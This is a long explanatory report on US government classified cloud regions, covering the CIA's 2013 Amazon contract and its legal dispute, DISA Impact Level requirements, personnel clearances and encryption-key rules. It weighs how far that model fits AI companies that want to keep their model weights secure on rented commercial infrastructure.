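# Classified government cloud regions as a model for protecting AI model weights on commercial infrastructure

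## What a classified cloud region is and why AI companies look to it

A classified cloud region is a group of data centers that a commercial company builds and runs, and that the United States government has approved to hold Secret or Top Secret information. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run such facilities for intelligence agencies and the military. These customers rent computing much as businesses do elsewhere, but the machines have no connection to the internet and the people who work on them have passed government background investigations.

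Companies that develop the most capable AI models also need to keep their model weights secret on rented machines. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. Intelligence agencies rent from the same suppliers under some of the strictest secrecy rules anywhere, so their arrangement looks like one that AI companies could adopt. How well it would work for them depends on which parts the supplier provides and which the state provides.

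### Cloud regions and the people who run them

Hyperscalers are companies that run cloud data centers at very large scale. One of them, Amazon Web Services (AWS), defines a region as a physical location where it clusters data centers. Each AWS region has at least three physically separate groups of data centers, and customers rent servers and storage from the region as a unit. AWS also groups its regions into partitions. According to its documentation page *Partitions*, login credentials from one partition do not work in another, and services that copy data between regions cannot copy it across partitions. The Chinese regions form one partition, and GovCloud, for US government work, forms another. Commercial cloud regions can therefore be separated to different degrees, and classified regions are the most separated.

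Customers make requests through the control plane, the software a provider uses to create, configure and manage their cloud resources. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* describes what happens when a customer requests a new server: the control plane finds a physical machine with spare capacity, allocates a network connection, prepares a disk, issues credentials and attaches the firewall rules. The running server is part of the data plane. The control plane matters for secrecy because anyone who controls it can start machines and issue credentials without going near the building. A region with no internet connection could still be reached from outside if it were managed by a control plane somewhere else.

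The provider's own staff can also come into contact with customers' data. At Microsoft, data center technicians install, repair and replace equipment, and may handle the drives that hold this data. Microsoft encrypts the drives and doesn't give the technicians the keys. Engineers maintain the software, which mostly runs without them. By default they have no standing access to customers' content, and an engineer who needs access must request temporary rights, which Microsoft limits to the task and logs. For many services, customers can also require that such requests get their approval, through a feature called Customer Lockbox. A request expires if the customer doesn't answer within four days. But Microsoft doesn't ask for the customer's approval in some cases, including major outages, security incidents and legal demands for data. Microsoft also manages the encryption keys unless the customer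 arranges otherwise.

AWS has gone further with its main server-rental service. It says a typical commercial hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine among several customers, gives administrators full access to the system. AWS's own design, Nitro, has no administrator login. AWS states that no employee can log in to the host machine or read a customer's memory, and that staff can send the machine only a limited set of logged maintenance commands. Engineers therefore can't examine a subtle fault where it occurs and have to reproduce it on separate test hardware. For services without this design, AWS restricts and monitors staff access but does not rule it out.

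These are the providers' own accounts, and even if they are accurate, customers must still place considerable trust in the provider. AWS can still update the Nitro software that its customers' workloads run on, so customers depend on whoever writes and approves the updates. A trust boundary is the line between the people and components a system must rely on and those it needs protection from. In an ordinary region, the provider's developers are inside that boundary, and to some extent so are its technicians. Confidential computing is an attempt to move them outside it, using hardware that keeps data encrypted or isolated while in use so that the machine's operator cannot read it.

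### Classification, clearance and authorization

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the basic rules for classifying government information. *Acronyms and Definitions*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), still defined classified information by that order in June 2026. The order establishes three levels according to the harm that officials could reasonably expect from a leak: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Only designated officials may classify information, and only if the government owns, controls or produced it, or had others produce it for the government. A company therefore cannot classify its own trade secrets, even if a leak would be dangerous.

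A personnel clearance is an agency's finding, after an investigation, that a person is eligible to see classified information. Before seeing any, the person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and need the information for their work. Companies need an equivalent called a facility clearance. Under the eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a company cannot apply for its own clearance. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it, and the company's access must meet a legitimate government need. An AI developer that only wants its own secrets guarded as well as the government's does not meet that requirement. Even a cleared company needs separate approval to store classified material. For the most tightly held intelligence, agencies use a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, or SCIF, which is a room or building that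 the government has approved for the purpose.

Computer systems go through their own approval process, which ends in an authorization. NIST, the US standards agency, defines this as a senior official's decision to let a system operate and to explicitly accept the risk of doing so. Older documents call it accreditation, a term that suppliers still use and that NIST defines in nearly the same way. In granting an authorization, a named official has reviewed an agreed set of safeguards and taken responsibility for the remaining risk, but has not certified that the system is safe.

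The last term is the air gap, which means that a system has no network connection to the internet or other less trusted networks. To move data across, someone copies it to a removable drive and carries it over by hand, as TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* explains. Classified regions are less isolated than the term suggests. AWS advertises "complete physical and network isolation" for its Top Secret cloud, and on the same page offers dedicated lines into it from suitable networks on customers' premises. The region is cut off from the public internet, but its users can reach it from their own secure offices.

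### What there is to steal

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model performs well. One trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up about one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. Storing them at two bytes each doubles the file size. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, written during an earlier generation of models, already described the weights of Anthropic's Claude as a "terabyte-sized file".

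*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organization RAND, explains why a thief needs only one copy of a model's weights. The weights are the product of the computing, data and improvements in method that make AI development expensive. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since surpassed. A thief who has the weights can skip that work, needing only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which the weights themselves may reveal. The developer still has the original, so it may not notice the theft. It also cannot monitor how the stolen copy is used, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could remove the model's safeguards and redistribute an unrestricted version.

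Whether stealing the weights is enough to use the model depends on the thief. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of what countries can do if they lose access to foreign AI, notes that no one can use a large model with the weights alone. The Chinese developer Moonshot recommends running its Kimi K3 model on 64 or more accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI models. A foreign intelligence service can get that many. A lone hacker would have more trouble, but could still sell the weights or post them online.

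There is little public evidence of such thefts. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing models from Meta and the French company Mistral. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. These findings presumably differ because a leak does not necessarily count as a theft. Other thefts may have gone undetected, since a competent spy service would try to leave no evidence.

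Model weights are in some ways well suited to storage in a highly secured environment. They are a single file that almost nobody needs to read in full, because most uses only require sending the model a question and getting an answer back. Their size also makes them slow to copy out over a restricted connection. A terabyte takes about 13 minutes to transfer at ten gigabits per second, but about three months at one megabit per second. The methods behind a model are much harder to secure. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that this knowledge is spread across code, messages and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can reveal some of it.

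A classified cloud region is an imperfect model for an AI company because the company's customers are on the public internet, whereas an intelligence agency's analysts work inside the isolated system. RAND noted that customers' demand for constant online access limits how far a commercial developer can isolate its models.

That demand also explains why the weights are so often on other companies' machines. Google has its own data centers, but developers without a cloud business, including OpenAI and Anthropic, rent much of their capacity. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they serve users, contrasts serving with training, which tends to run on uniform, purpose-built clusters under tighter control. Serving users means spreading copies of the model, each containing the complete weights, over rented accelerators and shared data centers in many places.

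### The precedent, and who plays which part

The government's classified cloud regions are an attractive model for AI companies. The AWS Top Secret cloud, which grew out of a 2013 contract with the CIA, now spans several regions and has cleared US citizens on hand around the clock. AWS's Secret cloud meets Impact Level 6 (IL6), the Defense Department's category for cloud services that hold information classified up to Secret. AWS announced a second Secret region, Secret-West, in 2025, and has since opened its Secret cloud to cleared companies as well as government agencies.

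Security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026). The draft bases its building requirements on SCIF construction rules, with a mapping from IL6 promised for later. Security Level 5 (SL5) is RAND's highest level of weight security, meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. The draft centers on the weight enclave, an inner isolated zone whose machines have direct access to protected weights.

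The CIA stores its secrets on Amazon's cloud in a region separate from the commercial ones, and it does not rely on Amazon's promises alone. Its use of Amazon therefore does not by itself show that an AI model would be safe there. Keeping a secret on someone else's machines involves four roles, and the government fills most of them when the secret is its own.

| Role | Classified data in a classified region | Model weights in an ordinary region |
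|---|---|---|
| Owner of the secret | The state | The AI company |
| Host | A hyperscaler | A hyperscaler or another data center operator |
| Rule-maker | The state, through orders, regulations and authorizations | Nobody with comparable power; the company and the host negotiate a contract |
| Punisher | The state, with sanctions specific to classified information | The state, if it chooses to prosecute under general law; the company can only dismiss or sue |

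A government that stores classified data with a cloud provider can tell the provider what to build, inspect the result, decide who may work there and prosecute anyone who betrays its trust. An AI company can write demands for protecting its model weights into a contract, and a very large customer may get many of them accepted, but the company cannot grant security clearances or prosecute anyone.

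What the state demands in a classified region comes down to six conditions:

- Isolation from the internet and from the provider's ordinary regions, which has to include the control plane.
- Approved buildings, constructed and guarded to a government standard.
- Cleared people, both among the users and among the staff who keep the machines running.
- Dedicated and inspected hardware, so that no outsider's software shares the machines and someone has checked the equipment for tampering.
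- Independent authorization, in which someone outside the host company judges the safeguards and accepts the remaining risk. Thiergart and colleagues give the approval of buildings to a chief security officer or site security manager in place of a government official. That can keep the decision out of the host's hands, though if the officer works for the AI company it is still exposed to the company's deadlines.
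- Legal penalties. Everyone who receives access to classified information also receives training on the criminal, civil and administrative sanctions for failing to protect it.

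## 2013 to 2017, the CIA and the first air-gapped Amazon regions

In February 2013 the CIA hired Amazon to build a cloud for Top Secret intelligence. Until then each US intelligence agency had largely built and run its own systems. Nextgov's *Daring Deal* (2014) reports that the agencies spent $8 billion on information technology in 2013, and that officials hoped a shared cloud would prevent intelligence gaps like those before the attacks of September 11, 2001. John Edwards, later the CIA's chief information officer, recalled in Defense One's *CIA's Cloud is 'Pretty Close' to Invincible, CIO Says* (2017) that buying an application often took months or years, and that the agency started again if it didn't work. The CIA also wanted to keep far more data. FCW's *CIA commits to the cloud* quotes Gus Hunt, the agency's chief technology officer, as saying that it was trying to "collect everything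 and hang on to it forever", because the value of a piece of information might only appear years later.

In 2011 the leaders of the U.S. intelligence agencies argued over whether to build a cloud or buy one, and they ended up doing both. The National Security Agency (NSA) opened its own cloud in 2013, and the CIA sought a commercial one for all 17 agencies. A former intelligence official told Nextgov that the agencies mainly wanted speed and the steady improvements that commercial customers were getting, and that cost mattered less. "We decided we needed to buy innovation," the official said. The cloud had to be secure, but security was not the reason the agencies bought one.

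### What the CIA asked for

In June 2012, the CIA requested proposals for what it called Commercial Cloud Services, or C2S. Much of what is public about it comes from the legal dispute that followed. In *Amazon Web Services, Inc. v. The United States*, Judge Thomas Wheeler (2013) summed up the request as one for an established provider to build "a custom clone of its public cloud". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears complaints about federal contracts, described the arrangement in its own ruling, *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013). The provider would install the copy on government premises, modify it where necessary and operate it. Agencies could rent bare servers and storage and run everything else themselves, or have the provider also manage the operating systems and supporting software.

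Only companies that already ran a large public cloud could qualify. Microsoft and AT&T protested the qualification rules, and the CIA rewrote them. IBM, Amazon and a third company, unnamed in both rulings, reached the final round.

According to GAO, the contract's $600 million ceiling applied to a base period of nine months of setup and four years of orders, with options to extend for three and then two more years. News reports usually give the value as up to $600 million over the full ten years.

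Wheeler's opinion reproduces the CIA's ratings of the two leading bids:

| Factor | Amazon | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Technical approach, demonstration | Very good | Marginal |
| Technical approach, written | Exceptional | Very good |
| Service guarantees | Very good | Satisfactory |
| Management | Satisfactory | Very good |
| Confidence from past performance | High | Moderate |
| Security | Pass | Pass |
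| Price as evaluated by the CIA | $148.06 million | $93.9 million |
| Overall risk | Low | High |

Amazon won although it cost $54 million more over five years. The official who chose it wrote that its technical solution justified the difference, because it would "lower barriers to entry" for users and make agencies more likely to adopt the cloud. One weakness in IBM's bid was that it had not shown that IBM's public cloud could auto-scale customers' own applications, which means automatically adding and removing servers as demand changes. The CIA also distrusted IBM's low price. IBM wanted a guaranteed minimum payment of $39 million, against Amazon's $25 million, and the right to renegotiate after the second year if the agencies bought too little.

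The CIA graded security pass or fail and judged that both Amazon and IBM could meet its minimum. It then chose Amazon for its usability and technical quality, so Amazon's win is not evidence that its cloud was more secure than IBM's.

### The protest and the court ruling

IBM filed a protest with GAO twelve days after the award. It argued in part that the CIA had disregarded five outages in Amazon's public cloud during 2012. GAO rejected that argument because the evaluators had known of news reports about the outages and reasonably found them too vague to count. But in June 2013 GAO upheld the protest on two other grounds and recommended that the CIA reopen the competition.

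One ground concerned how the CIA had compared the bidders' prices, which it did using six hypothetical orders. One of these involved processing 100 terabytes of data on large clusters of machines. IBM's final bid priced a single run for each order, so the CIA scaled the figure up to a year of continuous work. GAO found that the CIA didn't know how many runs Amazon's price covered, and so could not show that it had compared the two bids on the same basis.

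The other ground concerned malicious software. Under the CIA's standard terms, the contractor had to certify that it would work to keep all the software it supplied free of viruses, including any that could expose data. After choosing Amazon, the CIA agreed to limit this promise to software that Amazon had developed. That excluded other suppliers' products in Amazon's bid, such as the MySQL database and Red Hat's version of Linux. The contracting officer testified that he would have objected if the agency had looked more closely at the change. The CIA pointed out that the cloud still had to pass the government's own security assessment, which covers protection against malicious code. GAO was not persuaded, partly because Amazon also no longer had to report malicious code immediately.

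The CIA reopened the bidding on July 9, according to the law firm Jackson Kelly's newsletter *Short Takes* (2013), and Amazon sued two weeks later. Wheeler ruled for Amazon from the bench on October 7 and issued his written opinion on October 31. IBM had withdrawn from the dispute that week under pressure from the government, according to *IBM Backs Out Of $600M CIA Cloud Contract Row With Amazon* (Russell-Kraft, 2013).

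Wheeler held that IBM's bid was so much weaker that it would have lost anyway, so any errors had not harmed it. He also concluded that IBM had deliberately changed its price for the data-processing order so that it would have something to protest if it lost. IBM denied this. He agreed with the CIA that the virus clause was redundant, and noted that IBM had asked for similar limits on its own responsibility.

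The dispute did not settle whether the outside software was safe. The CIA could accept a weaker promise from its supplier because the government would examine the system itself. An AI company that rents machines has no such assessment unless it arranges one, so it would have more reason to insist on the clause. The CIA later asked for more as well. The Intelligence Community's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Statement of Work (SOW)* (2020), a draft for the contract that would succeed C2S, required providers to submit questionnaires on third-party software suppliers, down to the third level of subcontractors.

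### How the Top Secret region works

The region went live in August 2014. AWS now calls it Top Secret-East and describes it as the first air-gapped commercial cloud that the government approved for classified work. Douglas Wolfe, then the CIA's chief information officer, told an industry event that the agency had given Amazon only concrete pads and electrical power, and that Amazon had supplied the rest in less than 18 months (AIwire, *Spy Agency Adding Capabilities to its AWS Cloud*, 2015).

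The buildings stand on CIA premises, behind what Edwards called the agency's "guards, gates and guns" in IBTimes UK's *The CIA's private cloud is 'pretty close' to invincible*. Amazon owns the machines inside and its engineers maintain them, as they do in its public data centers. The region has three geographically dispersed zones, so the others can keep running if one site fails.

Amazon runs a copy of its public cloud on these machines. The region has no internet connection, so it needs its own control plane inside the boundary. Analysts reach it from the intelligence agencies' shared private network.

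All 17 agencies share the region. Administrators restrict each analyst's access by identity, and the system logs all activity for near real-time analysis. The CIA and Amazon added what Edwards called security overlays on top of the air gap. GovTech Review's *CIA CIO calls AWS's cloud a "godsend"* reports that, according to another CIA official, Amazon disclosed during negotiations how it protects customers' data internally and then made changes the agency asked for. This is the buyer's account, but the request for a modified copy makes it plausible.

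Amazon requires security clearances for the staff who operate its air-gapped regions, which it calls Amazon Dedicated Clouds. Applicants for one engineering job there, advertised as *ADC Engineer II, AI/ML ADC*, must already hold a Top Secret clearance with access to the most tightly held intelligence, and must have taken a polygraph test. They must also accept equivalent vetting by each agency they work for. The notice is recent, and the rules in 2014 may have been different.

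Isolation and clearances reduce the risk from people who can access the region, but the CIA must still trust Amazon's other programmers. The region is a clone of the public cloud, so it runs largely on code that Amazon wrote for its public customers. If someone hid a flaw in that code, the CIA's copy could have it too. The flaw would be harder to exploit there, since the attacker would still need a way to send commands in or get data out.

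### How updates and new services get in

Amazon constantly updates its public cloud, and the isolated copy falls behind unless someone transfers the new software to it. Published descriptions mostly cover how customers move their own software and are less clear about how Amazon transfers its updates.

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the Defense Department's IT agency, long relied on slow transfer methods such as burning CDs by hand. Its software developers gained a faster route when DISA won approval to use an Amazon transfer service (Mohseni, 2025, *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers*).

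That service is a cross-domain solution, a controlled crossing between networks of different sensitivity. AWS (2024) describes two kinds:

- A one-way transfer device sends data along a single strand of optical fiber with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. The receiving side has nothing to transmit with, so data can't flow back. Engineers call such a device a diode, after the electronic component.
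- A data guard is a hardened server with a separate network card for each network. It can pass data in both directions, but it inspects everything against a set of rules and blocks whatever looks suspect or unfamiliar.

AWS sells its own service, AWS Diode, for moving files into a classified region. The customer places files in Amazon storage on the less sensitive side, and the service delivers them to the classified region. It can carry compiled code as well as documents, so developers can build software outside the region and run it inside. Although the link is one-way, a region connected to it is not strictly air-gapped.

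A device that only lets data in prevents a thief from sending model weights back out through it. It offers much less protection against malicious software, which travels in the permitted direction but must still pass the inspection.

Once software is inside, cleared engineers install it. In its notice, Amazon asks them to handle launches "from ordering hardware to deploying software". In another notice, it asks engineers to keep the region's release process in step with the commercial regions and to tell the teams that own each service how it runs behind the air gap. Some information therefore also leaves the region through these engineers. Amazon doesn't explain in either notice who checks what they pass on.

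The government then has to approve each new service, which is one reason services arrive later than in public regions. Under the CIA's 2020 draft, officials decide which services to assess first by weighing how much the agencies need each one, how good its documentation is and how many people the provider has available to evaluate, deploy and maintain it. The draft also requires providers to supply cleared technical staff, and a shortage of them could delay a service that is otherwise ready.

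AWS's announcements show the delays. AWS opened its Secret region in 2017 and later announced the approval of 11 more services there. Its managed network firewall reached that region in August 2025, after it was already available in commercial regions. AWS says security rules often delay outside companies by 18 to 24 months, though it gives that figure while promoting a program to shorten the wait.

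In 2014, Wolfe said the CIA would be able to adopt Amazon's new cloud products as they appeared. Amazon had made more than 200 improvements to its cloud the year before. In 2020, the agency listed "technical parity" across its networks among the objectives for its next contract, which suggests that the gap had bothered it.

Other companies' software enters the regions through a classified version of AWS Marketplace, an online catalog where agencies can test a product before buying it. AWS first deployed it in 2016, and it held 170 products from 30 suppliers when it reached the Secret region. Edwards said in 2017 that his agency could download an application in minutes and try it on its own data. This sped up the slow purchasing he remembered, at least for products already in the catalog, but it also increased reliance on the outside software that had concerned GAO.

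Much about the region remains secret. In 2014 the CIA and Amazon both declined to tell Nextgov what the cloud could do. The contents of the security overlays are not public. It is also not publicly known how thoroughly anyone inspects Amazon's code before it runs there, or whether the region has ever been breached. An AI company can copy the general layout from public documents, but those documents lack the details needed to judge how well it works.

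### What officials said about security

Most public judgments of the region come from the CIA or Amazon, often at events Amazon hosted. Before the launch, a senior CIA official told Nextgov that the cloud would be at least as safe as the agency's existing data centers. Wolfe was more guarded in February 2015, when he called the project "a big bet" and admitted that adoption had fallen short of his hopes. AIwire attributed the shortfall partly to lingering worries about security. Wolfe also played down the danger of depending on one supplier, but said he wanted to avoid proprietary dead ends.

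Some users thought the cloud was safer. Jason Hess managed cloud security at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the first agency to put an application in the region. He told an Amazon-sponsored conference that replacing many older data centers with one infrastructure reduced complexity and made it easier to protect (Darrow, 2015, *Intelligence community loves its new Amazon cloud*). An engineer at the defense contractor Raytheon described early problems with auto-scaling, the feature on which the CIA had marked IBM down.

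Hess had a point, since a defender has less to overlook in one well-understood system than in dozens of old ones. But with a single system, one mistake or one dishonest administrator could expose many agencies' secrets. Snowden, who had taken NSA documents in 2013, was the obvious example of the danger from insiders. In its 2020 draft, the CIA addressed that danger by requiring a joint insider-threat program that would monitor the provider's administrators as well as the agencies' users.

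CIA officials made their boldest claims about the cloud's security later, again at Amazon's events. In 2017 Edwards said that nothing in computing was totally invincible, but that the CIA's cloud was "pretty close". Defense One's *CIA Official* (2018) reports that his colleague Sean Roche said a year later that the cloud "on its weakest day" was more secure than the older design of separate office machines and servers. Roche explained that agencies had been adding new security software to systems that were often decades old and that their staff didn't always understand.

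Roche's comparison limits what an AI company can conclude from the claim. The CIA was replacing aging equipment, so any competent modern cloud would have provided some of its gain. AI companies already rent modern clouds, so their gain would have to come from the isolation, the guarded site and the cleared staff. None of these officials published figures that separate those effects.

Amazon used the CIA's choice to reassure other customers. Andy Jassy, then head of AWS, told Fortune that security-conscious companies now thought that if AWS was good enough for the CIA, it was "probably good enough for us". But those companies were buying space in the public cloud, not in an air-gapped region like the CIA's.

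The CIA was still pleased with its decision a decade later. Its 2020 draft called cloud computing "transformational" and said it had made applications more secure and quicker to develop. The draft was addressed to possible suppliers, which makes it somewhat better evidence than a speech given at Amazon's invitation, though it is still the CIA's opinion of its own decision. At Amazon's annual conference in December 2024, the CIA's chief information officer, La'Naia Jones, praised a "phenomenal relationship", and the NSA's technology chief, Scott Fear, said that his agency was three or four years into moving its capabilities to Amazon. Nextgov's *A decade-old risk led to 'phenomenal partnership'* reported their remarks and noted that for much of the decade no other commercial provider had met the requirements for Top Secret data. The worry about depending on one supplier had therefore been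 reasonable, and in 2020 the CIA chose five companies for the successor contract.

### The Secret region of 2017

On November 20, 2017, Amazon opened a second kind of classified region, for information up to the Secret level, which intelligence agencies could use through C2S. Marzouk reports in *AWS stores US spy agency data in Secret Region* that Edwards predicted it would do for Secret work what the first region had done for Top Secret work.

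The larger change was that other parts of the government could now use the region if they had access to a Secret-level network and signed their own contracts (AWS, 2017). The Defense Department was the natural customer, and DISA had already given the region a provisional authorization at IL6. A military office could therefore rent an existing isolated region without commissioning one or joining the CIA's contract.

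AWS said it was now the only commercial provider with regions for every level from unclassified to Top Secret. Microsoft had announced a competing service for the Secret level, Azure Government Secret, a month earlier, according to Firstpost's *Amazon Web Services announces a new 'Secret Region'* (2017).

Days before the launch, news broke that the Defense Department had left nearly ten years of internet surveillance data in unsecured storage on Amazon's ordinary cloud (Rama, 2017). In a region with no internet connection, the same mistake would not have exposed the files to the public, but it could still have exposed them to cleared users who had no need to see them.

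## The rules that make a commercial provider an approved host

The CIA had negotiated its own terms with a single supplier, but the Defense Department has far too many offices for each to do the same. In January 2015 DISA therefore published a common guide to what a provider must do before it can hold military data. DISA had approved AWS's Secret region under these rules by the time the region opened in 2017. The guide is public, and DISA has revised it several times since 2015.

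### How the guide changed

DISA's *Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* replaced a model with six levels of sensitivity, according to its second edition (2016). The agency merged level 1, for public information, into level 2, and level 3 into level 4. It kept the old numbers for consistency, so the levels in use today are 2, 4, 5 and 6.

The agency also relaxed its demands for Levels 5 and 6. NIST maintains a catalog of security controls, such as screening staff or logging access. Agencies start from a baseline, a preset selection of controls for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high damage. The old model had used the high baseline for Levels 5 and 6. DISA moved both to the moderate baseline because it suited most of the systems heading for commercial clouds. FedRAMP, which assesses cloud services for the whole federal government, did not yet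 have a high baseline. Military offices with more sensitive systems had to keep them in a suitably assessed facility, usually a military one, or pay the provider for extra protection. For classified systems, DISA added 94 controls, some of which were the customer's responsibility.

DISA later reversed this. Its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) requires IL6 services to meet the high baseline and gave providers that already had an authorization 30 days to submit a plan for reaching it. A Secret cloud could therefore have run for years on the moderate baseline plus the additions for classified systems. Any proposal to use IL6 as a standard for model weights needs to specify which edition of the requirements it means.

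The 2025 guide covers providers, and its companion, DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide Overview* (2025), covers their customers. The companion divides the security work according to what the customer rents. A military office that rents bare servers must secure the operating systems, applications and network defenses itself, while the provider secures the physical hardware. If the office rents a finished application, the provider secures nearly everything. The two sides must write this division into their service agreement. When the Defense Department left surveillance files exposed in 2017, the failure was the customer's, and stricter approval of the provider would not have prevented it. An AI company that rents servers to run its models has the same large share of the security work as a military office that rents bare servers.

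### The four Impact Levels

An Impact Level combines the sensitivity of the information with the harm that its loss could do. DISA currently distinguishes these four:

| Level | Information | Who may share the hardware | Provider's staff with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public, or unclassified and of low sensitivity | Anyone | Any nationality |
| IL4 | Sensitive but unclassified, such as export-controlled data or health records | Anyone, with strong separation by software | US citizens, nationals and permanent residents |
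| IL5 | More sensitive unclassified information, including unclassified national security systems | Federal agencies | US citizens, nationals and permanent residents |
| IL6 | Classified up to Secret | Federal agencies, in buildings approved for classified work | US citizens |

The rules for IL5 are not entirely settled. In one part of its guide, DISA requires physical separation from customers outside the federal government. In another it accepts separation by software, and it notes that it is reviewing the matter with the NSA. In 2016 DISA wanted only staff who were US citizens to have potential access at IL5, but it now also allows permanent residents.

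The requirements tighten most between IL5 and IL6. An IL5 service must keep working if the military disconnects its own network from the internet, but the provider can still manage the service from a network that connects to the internet and the provider's corporate offices, and that may reach its sites around the world. DISA recommends separating management traffic from customer traffic, but concedes that it "cannot dictate" how a provider designs services that are not dedicated to the military. At IL6 the whole service is dedicated to the government, so the government can dictate the design.

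The guide covers systems only up to Secret. DISA writes it under a Defense Department instruction on cybersecurity, whereas Top Secret clouds developed in the intelligence agencies, whose systems follow rules from the Director of National Intelligence. The main one is Intelligence Community Directive 503, first issued in 2008. It makes the head of each agency responsible for the risks of that agency's systems and requires designated officials to authorize them. It also encourages agencies to accept one another's assessments, so that each new user of a shared system doesn't have to assess it again. The method is similar to the Defense Department's and draws on the same NIST catalog, but much less is public about what the intelligence agencies require from a provider. DISA refers military offices with work above Secret to the intelligence agencies' clouds.

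### What IL6 requires of the service

All the data must stay in places under exclusive American jurisdiction. For commercial buildings this normally means the fifty states, the District of Columbia and the US territories, and the provider must keep a current list of every location where the data might be. DISA says the rule is meant to prevent foreigners and foreign governments from seizing or misusing the data. It bars the provider from moving data to spare capacity outside these places, but it does not protect against a dishonest employee at an American site.

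The hardware, and the equipment the provider uses to manage it, must serve only federal customers, which excludes state and local governments. Software separation is enough between federal customers, so two agencies' programs can run on the same server. DISA is cautious about sharing mainly because a hostile customer could exploit a flaw in the software that divides up the machine, and because police with a warrant for one customer's data could seize a disk that also holds another's. Both threats come from outside the provider. Dedicated hardware does little to stop the provider's own administrators, since they run it too.

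An IL6 service must also be a closed environment. In 2016 DISA allowed it to connect only to SIPRNet, the Defense Department's Secret network. The 2025 edition also allows other approved circuits and connections to other agencies' Secret networks. The provider's management systems must be inside the closed environment, and engineers who work from another site need a dedicated Secret network there. Firewalls and intrusion detection separate the service from SIPRNet, and DISA wants them mainly to protect the military's network from attacks that come from the provider's.

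Some traffic still crosses ordinary lines. A commercial carrier can link SIPRNet to a provider's data center as long as strong encryption protects the link, and traveling senior officials can connect over the internet through approved gateways. Someone who taps those lines gets only encrypted data. The closed connection keeps outsiders away, but it also limits the provider more than the rules on location and hardware do. The provider can't run the region from its ordinary offices, and an intruder who takes over its commercial control plane has no direct route into the region.

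### The people who run it

Everyone at the provider with access to an IL6 system must be a US citizen. (An appendix to the 2025 guide lists permanent residents as acceptable administrators at IL6, but it refers back to the main text, which is stricter.) The minimum background check is a Tier 3 investigation, the one for a Secret clearance. If misconduct in the job could do damage across the government or worldwide, DISA requires Tier 5, the investigation for Top Secret.

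If a provider grants administrators rights only for a particular task and a limited time, the supervising administrator needs a Tier 5 background investigation but the subordinate needs only a Tier 3. Cleaners and repair workers who enter the server rooms need a Tier 3 or an escort. If the building also houses more sensitive work, everyone must meet the standard for entering the shared space. The provider must also have at least five people with Tier 5 investigations so that it can attend higher-level meetings with the government.

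These rules address the risk from insiders by taking away much of the provider's freedom to choose staff. DISA reasons that although the provider's employees normally have no permission to see customers' data, their duties could give them a way to reach it. But an investigation can only judge whether a person seems trustworthy, and Snowden, for example, had a clearance. Other rules therefore have to limit what employees can do once they have passed.

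One of those rules requires administrators of an IL6 service connected to SIPRNet to log in with a SIPRNet token, a physical device that holds a digital certificate. DISA runs the system behind these certificates, so in principle the government can lock out one of the provider's engineers without asking the provider. If its host agreed, an AI company could copy this arrangement fairly easily by issuing the credentials for the machines that hold its weights.

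### Encryption keys and suppliers

Customers at every level must be able to encrypt their stored data with keys that only they control. A military office can keep the keys on its own network, or in a device that it alone manages at the provider's site. It can also use the provider's key service if the NSA has evaluated and approved that service. The evaluation takes at least three months. The NSA prefers to test the service directly, but accepts the provider's assurances where testing isn't feasible.

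The rule that customers control the encryption keys limits the provider more than any other technical rule in DISA's guide, because it applies even to staff with every clearance. DISA expects encryption to make the data harder for an insider or a hacker to read, but doesn't promise to make reading it impossible. Customers can also destroy data without the provider's cooperation by deleting the keys.

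Encryption of this kind protects data only in storage. A computer has to decrypt data before working on it, and a model's weights stay in memory while it answers questions. The rule would protect copies of the weights on disk but not the many copies in use, which confidential computing is meant to protect.

The provider must also submit a plan for keeping counterfeit parts and malicious code out of the service and its management systems, and the government reviews the plan before it approves the service. The plan restricts what the provider may buy and how, but it describes procedures, so its approval doesn't show that anyone has examined the code itself. DISA leaves software "required to operate or configure" a service to a separate approval process, and doesn't specify whether it means the customer's tools or the provider's. An AI company would need to know which it means before relying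 on IL6 approval as evidence about a provider's control plane.

### Clearing the company

At IL6 the provider itself needs a facility clearance from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees contractors' handling of classified information for the Defense Department. The clearance depends on a contract with a form that specifies the classified work. But the military's purchasing rules normally require a provider to have its cloud authorization before it wins a contract, and an IL6 authorization depends on the clearance. DISA acknowledges that a provider without an existing IL6 authorization cannot get one before the award unless another contract has already put its service in a cleared building.

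The department's chief information officer can waive the requirement. A provider can also get its authorization after the award, but before anyone uses the service, if it builds a private version of its cloud in a government facility. The rule still favors companies that already do classified work.

Only a provider under contract to a federal department can offer an IL6 service, so a company can't obtain IL6 as a certificate to reassure its other customers. DISA doesn't consider such a service commercially available, even though it expects the infrastructure to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial cloud. Contractors that operate Secret systems for the military may, with approval, also keep their other Secret defense information there, but this permission doesn't cover a company's own model weights.

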